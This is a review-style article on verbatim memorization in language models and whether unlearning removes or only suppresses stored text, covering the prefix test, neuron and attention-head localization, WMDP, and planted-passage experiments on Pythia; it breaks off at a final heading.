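# Verbatim memorization and whether hazardous knowledge can be removed from language models

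## What verbatim memorization is and why it is used to study storage

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to produce a long sequence that exactly matches text from its training data. Large language models can do this with news articles, software licenses, poems and passages from novels. The ability first drew attention as a privacy and copyright problem. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, when The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4, prompted with the opening sentences of articles, reproduced large parts of them word for word.

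Researchers now also use recited text to study how models store knowledge. Some AI developers want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, from models they have already trained. Whether they can depends on how a model stores what it learned, which is hard to study when the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. A memorized passage has fixed wording, so researchers can look for the parts of the model that produce it, find out what triggers its recall, and test whether it comes back after they try to remove it.

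### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The usual design is the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out piece by piece. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Every layer has attention heads, which move information between positions: a head weighs the earlier tokens, gathers information from the ones it weights most, and writes the result into the current token's vector. After the heads comes an MLP, or feed-forward network, which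 works on each position separately. Its units are neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector $x$, and the strength of its response, $n_u(x)$, sets how much of its own output vector $w_u$ goes into the sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u(x)\,w_u$$

One common interpretation treats this as a memory, with the pattern as the key and the output vector as the stored value. Under this interpretation, neurons are an obvious place to look for memorized text. A crude way to delete a memory would be to set one $n_u$ to zero, which removes that neuron's contribution and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

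Weights are the numbers set during training, including the patterns neurons respond to and the vectors they add. Activations are the numbers a model computes from its weights for a particular input, such as $n_u(x)$. Anything a model keeps from its training data is in its weights.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights so that each token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they push down is the loss:

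$$L(x)=-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_t$ after seeing the tokens before it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as example conversations. Perplexity is the average loss per token, put through an exponential to make it readable: a perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity on text they have not seen, so a jump in perplexity after someone edits the weights is a sign of damage.

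### The prefix test

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large model can memorize some of its training text verbatim even when its average loss on that text is almost the same as on fresh text. For some years, people had taken the similar losses to mean that large models memorized very little. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights in its largest version, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorized, and checked them with OpenAI. More than 600 were verbatim training text. They called this extraction and framed it as an attack on privacy. Research on storage uses extraction as a measurement, because getting a model to output memorized text shows that the model has stored it.

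Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) use the standard measurement in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They split a passage from the model's training data into a prefix and a continuation. They then give the model the prefix and have it generate the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). If the output exactly matches the true continuation, the passage counts as extractable.

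The opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet can illustrate a test for verbatim memorization if, for simplicity, we treat each word as one token. The prefix is "From fairest creatures we desire increase", and the true continuation is "That thereby beauty's rose might never die". On an all-or-nothing test, a model passes only if it outputs exactly those seven words. If it ends on "fade" instead of "die", it fails even though six tokens match. Other studies count the matching tokens. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, try many prefixes from the same passage and record the longest match.

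Seven matching tokens would be weak evidence of memorization in practice. If a model guessed each next token of an unseen passage correctly nine times in ten, and the guesses were independent, it would get ten in a row right about 35% of the time and fifty in a row about 0.5% of the time. Carlini and Lee's group used a threshold of fifty tokens, roughly 25 words of their data.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how counting shorter matches as memorization increases false positives. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles written afterwards, which it cannot have memorized. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, measured on the newer articles, was 1.84%,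 so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With fifty-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A model can match a long passage word for word without having memorized it if the text is formulaic. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in the training data of a model called Pythia 6.9B. The model completed the list word for word, but so did an earlier version saved before training reached the list. A match is good evidence of memorization only when compared with a baseline, which can be either a model that wasn't trained on the text or similar text that the model wasn't trained on.

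### What makes a passage more likely to stick

Carlini and Lee's group ran the test on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. The share of passages they could extract rose steadily with the logarithm of three quantities.

One was model size, with a tenfold larger model reproducing 19 percentage points more of the test passages. Larger models also predict text better in general, so to see how much this contributed, the group gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of its successes were number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. Better general prediction therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

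The second factor was repetition. Models rarely recited text that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but often recited heavily duplicated text. Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorization but does not eliminate it, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe it as standard practice in their survey *Beyond the Black Box*. Carlini and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated data still recited 1.2% of the sequences that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the raw data.

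The third was the length of the prompt. The six-billion-weight GPT-Neo model recited 33% of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token one. (All these percentages come from a sample that deliberately overrepresents repeated text. For the Pile as a whole, the group's estimate for that model is at least 1%.)

Many passages come out only with a long prompt, even though the model's weights are the same as with a short one. A model's failure to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent, which matters most when someone is trying to delete it. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that a model can assign a passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text, but one still too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce the passage.

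### Why recited text is a useful probe, and two accounts of storage

Memorized text, such as a sonnet, is easier to study than a fact, such as the capital of a country, because researchers know exactly what the model should reproduce. A fact has many correct phrasings, a model might infer it from other facts, and researchers cannot tell which of many documents taught it. A fifty-token match with a memorized passage is very unlikely to be a guess, provided the text is not formulaic. Where the training data is public, as with the Pile, researchers can search it to confirm that the passage is there and count how often it appears. They can also insert a passage of their own into the training data and compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the passage.

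Researchers want to know what in the weights produces the recitation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that training a model to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so, and that one model may use crude recall for some tasks and quite abstract mechanisms for others.

Huang and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that the model has components dedicated to memorized text, such as a few neurons or a particular attention head. If so, localization (identifying the components responsible for an output) should succeed, and removal should be easy, because switching those components off would stop the model from reproducing a memorized passage without making its other writing worse.

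The second hypothesis is that the model rebuilds the passage each time from the features it learned for handling language in general, rather than retrieving it from a dedicated store. This is called entanglement, because the same weights serve the memorized passage and ordinary writing. It reverses the first hypothesis's predictions. Searches for a dedicated component should fail or disagree with one another. Blocking the passage for one prompt should leave it reachable from a slightly different one, and any change drastic enough to destroy it should make the model worse at other things. Huang and colleagues favor this view based on their own experiments, but other groups have reported particular neurons and attention heads that matter a great deal for recitation.

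Both hypotheses can be partly true. In the sonnet line, a model might need quite specific information to produce "beauty's rose", but the continuation "might never die" is nearly ordinary English. An experiment often used to support the first hypothesis is also ambiguous. If switching off a neuron stops the recitation, the neuron may have held the text, or it may only have helped trigger text stored elsewhere in the weights. The immediate result looks the same either way, but the passage is gone only if the neuron held it.

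### Unlearning, suppression and removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The idea grew out of European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers asked what that right could mean for a model trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find one document's contribution in the weights and delete it like an entry in a database. The sure way to undo a document's influence is to train a new model without it. This is often prohibitively expensive for a large model, so researchers are interested in cheaper methods that adjust the existing one.

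Such methods usually work with two collections of text, a forget set that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a clean example by inventing 200 authors, writing 20 questions and answers about each, and training models on all of it. A model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and still answer questions about the others, about real authors and about the world. None of the four methods tested did this well.

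The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss; gradient ascent changes them in the direction that raises it, on the forget set only, so that the tokens to be forgotten become less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, introduced it for specific passages and reported little or no damage to general ability in larger models, although trying to forget many passages at once did substantial harm. Later experience has been less kind, and *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, lists catastrophic loss of general ability among the risks of methods that change weights. Part of the trouble is visible in the formula for the loss. As a token's probability approaches zero, $-\log p$ grows without limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point.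 A common repair, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

with $\alpha$ setting how much weight to give to preservation.

Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once the model completed it no better than text it had never seen. This criterion tests the model's outputs, so a model can meet it either because the information has been removed from the weights or because it has been suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but harder to extract.

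Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a method has removed that date from a model. Then the weights it leaves behind should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from those it would have left had the true date been 1949. Write $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method. Removal requires

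$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

which says that the new weights and the answer share no information, so that even someone with full access to the weights could only guess. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to work out from other knowledge. Under suppression the model stops saying 1948, but the weights still bear the mark of 1948, and some other prompt or a little more training may bring it out.

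Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect signs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, and concludes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

### WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge means facts or skills that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers' main safeguard is to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, users can also retrain it to stop refusing. Removing the knowledge from the weights would be better than suppressing it, because jailbreaks couldn't extract it and getting it back would require teaching it to the model again.

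Testing for hazardous knowledge directly would mean publishing a list of dangerous questions with their answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, avoided this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about material that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, and discarded any they judged sensitive. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the public set has 3,668 according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The benchmark is still commonly used to evaluate unlearning. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, the forget set consists of papers and documents on the hazardous subjects, the retain set is general text from Wikipedia, and the WMDP questions are used only for testing.

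Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method and 29.3% after it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon, while one that can answer them may still be unable to combine what it knows. Inferring missing knowledge from a low score is sound for a model that never learned the material, but much less so after unlearning, because the score reflects only which of four letters the model picks, and a model with suppressed knowledge can do as badly as one with none.

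## The search for neurons and attention heads that hold a memorized passage

Tests of a model's output cannot show whether a memorized passage has been removed or only suppressed, so some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that produce the passage, hoping to delete only those. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Pratyush Maini and colleagues reserved certain neurons in image classifiers for memorizing mislabeled pictures, then switched those neurons off. An ordinary language model has no reserved neurons, so researchers have to search for the parts that hold a passage.

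### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave the model the first half of 100-token passages from the Pile, and it reproduced the second half perfectly for 442 of them. They compared these with 12,422 passages on which it got at most ten tokens right before its first mistake.

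They then compared gradients, which measure how much the loss on a passage would change if a weight moved slightly. The gradients were smaller overall for memorized passages, as expected, since the model already predicts that text well. Memorized passages also had more of their gradient in the lower layers, which process the input first, while the other passages had more in the higher layers. Partly memorized passages fell in between.

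Some of those weights matter for any text. To find the ones that matter for a particular memorized passage, Stoehr and colleagues adapted an objective from Maini's image work:

$$-L(x_{\text{mem}}) + D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the memorized passage. The second, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far its predictions on non-memorized passages have moved from the original predictions. Under this objective, the gradients were largest for head 2 in layer 1, particularly for the weights that determine what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

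This head attends to rare tokens. In a newsletter sign-up notice, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words. The correlation between a token's frequency in the dataset and the attention it got from the head was −0.97. Recitation also depends heavily on rare tokens. Replacing the single word "email" with a random token, about 20 tokens before the model's continuation began, reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses a passage's rare words as a signature to look it up.

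There are two reasons to be cautious about calling this a memorization head, as the researchers do. The head may simply detect unusual words, since they measured its preference for rare tokens across all their passages, most of which were not memorized. Other components stood out when they used a different technique, copying activations from a run on one version of a passage into a run on another.

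The gradients were nevertheless useful for unlearning. Fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients disrupted the memorized passages more than fine-tuning all the weights did, and changed the model's continuations of other passages less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. Even with the best choice of weights, Stoehr and colleagues found it difficult to remove a memorized passage without changing others.

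They also tried to rewrite passages by training the model to give a different, plausible continuation. This was harder than unlearning, probably because a passage counts as unlearned on an exact-match test as soon as the model gets one token wrong, whereas a rewrite requires the model to produce a whole series of specific tokens.

### Two tests of whether a method finds the right neurons

Stoehr and colleagues could not check their answer directly, because nobody knows where GPT-Neo stores a passage. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) had already introduced two tests that avoid this problem for neurons.

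In one test they planted the information themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors (the $w_u$ in the MLP formula) until the model had memorized the sentence. A localization method then had to nominate neurons without knowing which ones they had trained. Its score was

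$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of trained neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the set of nominated ones.

The other test used passages that models had memorized in pretraining, including addresses, poems and Bible verses. The true location of these passages is unknown, so Chang and colleagues switched off the selected neurons and measured the effect. If the localization is correct, the model should lose the target passage but keep its other memorized passages, and its perplexity on random text should change little.

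Researchers have compared five methods for finding the neurons that hold a memorized passage. Activations selects the neurons that respond most strongly while the model recites the passage. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model gets at reciting it. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's contribution by adding up gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal level. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn a mask over all the neurons together. The mask is trained to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model can still produce the passage, and both methods select the neurons that remain on.

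The methods ranked in much the same order on both tests, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming and Activations last. When the planted sentence occupied 0.1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete could select 0.5% in each layer, it found more than 80% of the correct neurons in three of the four models. The table gives the deletion test results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 0.5% of the neurons switched off.

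| Method | Target passage: change in tokens correct (percentage points) | Other memorized passages: change in tokens correct (percentage points) | Change in perplexity on random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | +0.11 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | +0.17 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | +0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | +0.05 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | +0.16 |
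| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.03 |

All five methods are far better than chance, but none is precise. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete took 57.7 points off the target passage and 14.7 off the others. The damage also had a pattern. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address hurt the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Chang and colleagues noticed that some web pages collect famous quotations from different works, so the model may have learned them together. Either Hard Concrete is too blunt to isolate one passage, or the model really does use the same neurons for related passages. The deletion test can't tell which. (Later work on the OLMo models edits directions in the weights, which cut across many neurons, instead of choosing individual neurons.)

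The planted sentences show that these methods can find a localized memory where one exists, but they don't show that pretraining creates localized memories. Chang and colleagues found some evidence that it doesn't. In GPT-2 XL, switching off neurons spread over nearly all the layers erased much more of a passage than switching off the same number in any single layer except the bottom one, where the damage extended to the other memorized passages too.

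Later tests have been less favorable to these methods. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025) retested them, along with Maini's, and found a trade-off between speed and effectiveness for most of the strategies it covered. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, applied several of them to Pythia 6.9B. Hard Concrete reduced the share of test passages the model recited exactly from 89.3% to only 87.6%, while Activations, the weakest method in Chang's tests, reduced it to 30.3%. These results aren't directly comparable with Chang's, because Chang and colleagues chose neurons separately for each passage and counted individual tokens, but the ranking of the methods evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

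### Early layers or late ones

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Stoehr and colleagues about which layers matter. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. In a bypassed layer, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions, but the MLP still runs.

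Menta and colleagues found that bypassing attention in many of the last six or so layers of the 24-layer GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced recitation and hardly affected scores on tests of reasoning and language. Bypassing it in the early layers ended recitation, but the model then produced incoherent text and scored no better than chance. They concluded that attention in the late layers is mainly responsible for memorization and that the early layers support general ability. The effect was weaker in larger models, and they did not test the MLPs.

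Their own mathematics suggests a different reading. Let $v$ be the vector a layer normally produces at the last position and $v'$ the vector it produces when bypassed. They show that

$$\|v'-v\|\le(1+\|W\|)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention the last token already pays to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and any earlier token's, $W$ is a linear approximation of the MLP, and $\varepsilon$ is the error due to that approximation. The bypass does little in a layer where the token mostly attends to itself anyway. But a disturbance in an early layer then passes through all the later ones, and each can multiply it by up to $(1+\|W\|)(1+\alpha)$. These are upper limits, so they show how far the damage could grow, not how far it does.

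This argument explains why a late bypass disrupts the model less than an early one, whether or not the text is memorized. Even a small disruption may end a recitation, because one wrong token breaks an exact match and can change the rest of the continuation, whereas a multiple-choice benchmark is less sensitive to such errors. An early bypass stops the model from writing anything coherent, so it would stop the recitation wherever the passage was stored. The experiment therefore could not have shown that the passage was stored in the early layers, even if it was.

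The two groups measured different things. Stoehr's gradients show where a small change to the weights would most affect the model's predictions of a passage. Menta's bypass shows whether the model can still recite when a given layer doesn't move information between positions. A layer can easily matter on one measure and not on the other.

They may also have been looking at different kinds of text, according to Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*. The three researchers recorded the attention weights of three Pythia models on memorized and non-memorized passages, and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the patterns into categories. Of the 54 sets of categories they tried, the best had three. "Guess" covers memorized passages in which much of the continuation follows from the prefix, for example because the text repeats or follows a template. "Recall" covers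 the other memorized passages, and the third category is non-memorized text. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, the networks scored at least 89 in every category, compared with a low of 65 under an older four-category scheme.

Dentan and colleagues then traced which layers the classifiers relied on. For guessed passages, the classifiers relied mostly on lower layers, where the patterns included direct links between repeated pieces of text. For recalled passages, they relied on the last few layers, where tokens attended to their immediate predecessors. Text that the model had not memorized depended more on the middle layers, which would explain why Menta and colleagues could bypass late attention with so little loss of performance. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of Stoehr's dataset was computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of a continuation predictable.

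This explanation fits both results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Attention patterns differ between the categories, but that doesn't show that recitation depends on them. The evidence also comes from one family of models and leaves out the MLPs. A direct test would bypass the same layers separately for guessed and recalled passages. Dentan and colleagues leave this to future work.

The most recent work on attention heads casts doubt on the idea that any particular group of them holds a memorized passage. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for heads that GPT-2 XL could do without when predicting Wikipedia text, and switched off 729 of its 1,200 heads. The model had recited 5,540 passages from a 32-token prefix, and it could still recite only 473 of them. Selecting heads with a different benchmark gave a different set of 558, and switching those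 off instead left 1,133 recitations.

Switching off 729 heads at random reduced recitation further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity from 10 to 147. With the selected heads off, perplexity fell slightly, to 9.2. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this trade-off on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so the result is little evidence of how the model's other abilities were affected. They infer that memorization is spread across the attention mechanism.

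Another of their measurements suggests that the passages were still in the weights. In the original model, the top-scoring next token led the runner-up by 7.7 on memorized text and 2.0 on other text. With the selected heads turned off, the leads were 3.9 and 1.8. The lead on memorized text was still about twice the lead on other text, but it was too small for the model to get through 32 tokens without an error. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or other ways of sampling might bring the text back.

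### A part can be necessary for recall and store nothing

Suppose a model has memorized Shakespeare's first sonnet and recites the second line when given the first. An attention head in an early layer copies information about unusual words to later tokens, so it adds information about "fairest" to the vector of the first line's last token. In a later layer, a neuron $u$ responds to that information, and its output vector $w_u$ makes "That thereby beauty's rose" more likely. If someone switches off the head, the neuron's response $n_u(x)$ drops to zero and the recitation stops.

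The experiment would identify the head as responsible because the head is necessary, but the head stores none of the sonnet and would work the same way for a recipe. The line is stored in $w_u$, which has not changed. The model would produce the line again if another prompt made the neuron respond, or if a little training gave the neuron a new trigger.

The head that Stoehr and colleagues found could well be of this kind, since it responds to rare words in general. Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence that passage-specific information need not be stored in attention heads. They froze the weights of a small Pythia model's attention heads and trained the rest of the model on passages it had not seen. When a passage was repeated often enough, the model still learned to recite about 40 tokens of it, roughly 80% of the length it recited when all its weights were trained. The frozen heads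 could not have stored anything about those passages, though the model still needed them to move information from the prefix to the tokens it was generating.

Switching parts off one at a time can also hide their importance. If two neurons each hold enough to produce the line, a researcher who removes them separately will see no difference and conclude that neither matters. Chang and colleagues saw signs of this kind of interaction. Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect directly, but it was not the best method for choosing a group of neurons to switch off, so the individual effects did not reliably predict the combined effect.

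Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to distinguish how a model starts reciting a passage from how it continues. They searched GPT-Neo 125M for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that account for a particular behavior. They shortened prefixes until the model stopped reciting, to find where one more token would make it produce the memorized text. They then built pairs of similar contexts that the model continued differently, and swapped activations between them to see which connections mattered.

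A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, was mostly responsible for starting a recitation, and a circuit of 14 connections was responsible for continuing it. Disrupting the larger circuit also interrupted recitations already under way, reducing the model's accuracy on memorized next tokens from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit had much less influence over whether a recitation began. Both circuits were found using Wikipedia text. Disrupting them also stopped recitation of code and web pages, but using them to induce recitation in other kinds of text worked much less well.

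Lasy and colleagues were themselves skeptical of a circuit with 14 connections. The results depended heavily on their matched pairs, and neither circuit worked when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead. Many of the examples they print are formulaic biographies of athletes, so completing them may be closer to guessing than to recall.

Lasy and colleagues hypothesize that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread through the model. This would explain why they could interrupt recitation so easily when Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized passages hard to dislodge. They suggest that safeguards might work better if they targeted the trigger rather than the stored information. That could be sensible for a company that wants its chatbot to stop reciting news articles. But it would suppress the text without removing it, so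 anyone who found another way to trigger it could still retrieve it.

### From components to token positions

Zhang, Shang and Li take a different approach and ask at which tokens recitation occurs. They compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the particular passages. At each position $t$, they compute

$$\omega_t=\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

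where $p_t$ is the probability that the model under study gives to the token at that position and $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. In the sonnet, both models might expect "die" after "might never", which would put $\omega_t$ near zero, but only a model that had seen the poem would give "rose" a high probability after "beauty's".

Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference. To check that the measure reflected exposure, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without planted sequences. $\omega_t$ identified the tokens that had gained most from the training almost perfectly. A single high value of $\omega_t$ can still reflect ordinary, useful learning.

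They use these positions to calibrate a detector that reads the activations in one layer as the model generates text. When the detector responds strongly enough, the program adjusts the activations to make the memorized token less likely. On Pythia 6.9B, this reduced exact recitation from 89.3% to 7.0% of test passages, a far larger drop than Hard Concrete achieved. But perplexity rose by half, from 19.5 to 29.2, so the correction also interfered with a lot of ordinary text. The correction worked less well on heavily repeated text. After fine-tuning on made-up personal records, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 77% of those that appeared three times in the training data, and the correction cut this to 1%. For records that appeared eight times, it cut the figure only from 100% to 84%.

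The method does not change the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use it to reduce recitation, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the correction.

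## The Pythia experiment: planting passages and tracing their recall

Searches for a memorized passage usually start from a finished model, so nobody knows what that model would have written if the passage had been missing from its training data. To make this comparison possible, Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training text in its exact order, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). They trained two copies of a single checkpoint a little further on the same stretch of the Pile. For one copy, the treatment model, they replaced a tiny share of the text with their own passages, repeated at regular intervals. They left the text unchanged for the other copy, the control model.

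The researchers planted 256-token extracts from news stories, Wikipedia, academic papers, novels and code, all published after the Pile's cutoff date. They checked that no extract shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They also made a second version of each extract by randomly shuffling its tokens, which keeps the ordinary vocabulary but leaves almost no structure to predict.

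### Why plant passages at all

Sentences that occur often in web text may also be simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that it is hard to tell whether a finished model recites a sentence because it is simple or because it appeared often in training. Researchers can separate these two causes by choosing the passages and setting the number of repetitions.

The control model also shows how much of a passage the model could have produced without training on it. Another way to measure this is to delete the passage from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is expensive and can give the wrong answer. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected sequences that their models completed word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained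 again. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some had near-copies in the data, some shared shorter fragments with other documents, and some followed a pattern such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that matched only partly, the figure fell to about 1%. Using a passage written after the Pile was collected avoids most of these problems.

### What it takes to store a passage

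Huang and colleagues think that a single exposure is rarely enough for a model to memorize a passage, even though people sometimes find models reciting text that occurs only once in the training data. They estimated that 94% of the passages Pythia 6.9B recited occurred at least once in every five million training examples, and they read the remaining 6% themselves. Of those, just over half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. About a fifth were variants of more common text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact search undercounted them. The rest continued a regular pattern or combined familiar phrases.

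They then tested single exposures by putting a planted passage into one batch of training data and continuing with ordinary text for 200 steps. Recall was best 25 to 100 steps after the exposure and worse with larger batches, in which a single passage has less influence on the weights. With 128 examples in a batch, the 6.9B model recalled about 12 tokens at its best, compared with about 5 tokens of shuffled passages at any batch size. Twelve tokens is far short of the 50 that Carlini and Lee's group required, and the result probably overstates the effect of a single exposure, because Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 examples and made smaller changes to the weights at that stage of training. The test covered only 16 passages.

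*Hubble* supports the view that models trained from scratch need repetition to memorize a passage verbatim. Wei and colleagues planted passages up to 256 times in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights. In an 8-billion-weight model, Wikipedia passages planted four times had a measurably lower loss than passages the model had never seen, but exact recall differed only at 16 copies. A few exposures can therefore leave a trace that a verbatim test misses. When Wei and colleagues trained on five times as much other text, the same number of copies produced less memorization. Repetition is not always sufficient. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither of its two models recited any of the passages planted up to 128 times in their training data, where the training loss skipped some tokens.

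*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. The study followed complex passages that two models had apparently seen only once. Some of these memories persisted through later training, and some passages that a model could not reproduce at one checkpoint came back at a later one without another exposure. Random changes to the weights could also bring passages back. But the models may have seen the text more than once, because Duan and colleagues had no control model and counted a passage as repeated only if another document shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with it. Two of their printed examples, an automated message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, are kinds of text that exist in many slightly different versions.

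Huang and colleagues also planted passages at three points in Pythia's training, after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. The 2.8B model memorized more after 20 repetitions than the 160M model did after 40. One would expect both results if a model memorizes a passage partly by using what it has already learned about language, since a better model has less left to learn.

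The trend may not continue to the end of training, since the last of the three checkpoints came from only a little more than halfway through. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that OLMo models learned new knowledge less well and forgot more in the final stages of training, and that checkpoints from the middle gave the best results overall. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) planted facts rather than passages and found no improvement at later checkpoints.

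The shuffled passages were harder to memorize than the originals, except in the 2.8B model at 10,000 steps. This counts against Stoehr and colleagues' speculation that a model simply looks passages up by their rare words, because shuffled text is full of unusual combinations that could serve as a label. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared more often. Later checkpoints also got better at memorizing shuffled text, so models seem to acquire some general ability to store arbitrary strings as well. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), an earlier fine-tuning study, similarly found that the best models recalled natural sentences well after two exposures but needed three for random words. They probably needed so few exposures because they were training on nothing else at the time.

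### Which recited tokens depend on the prompt

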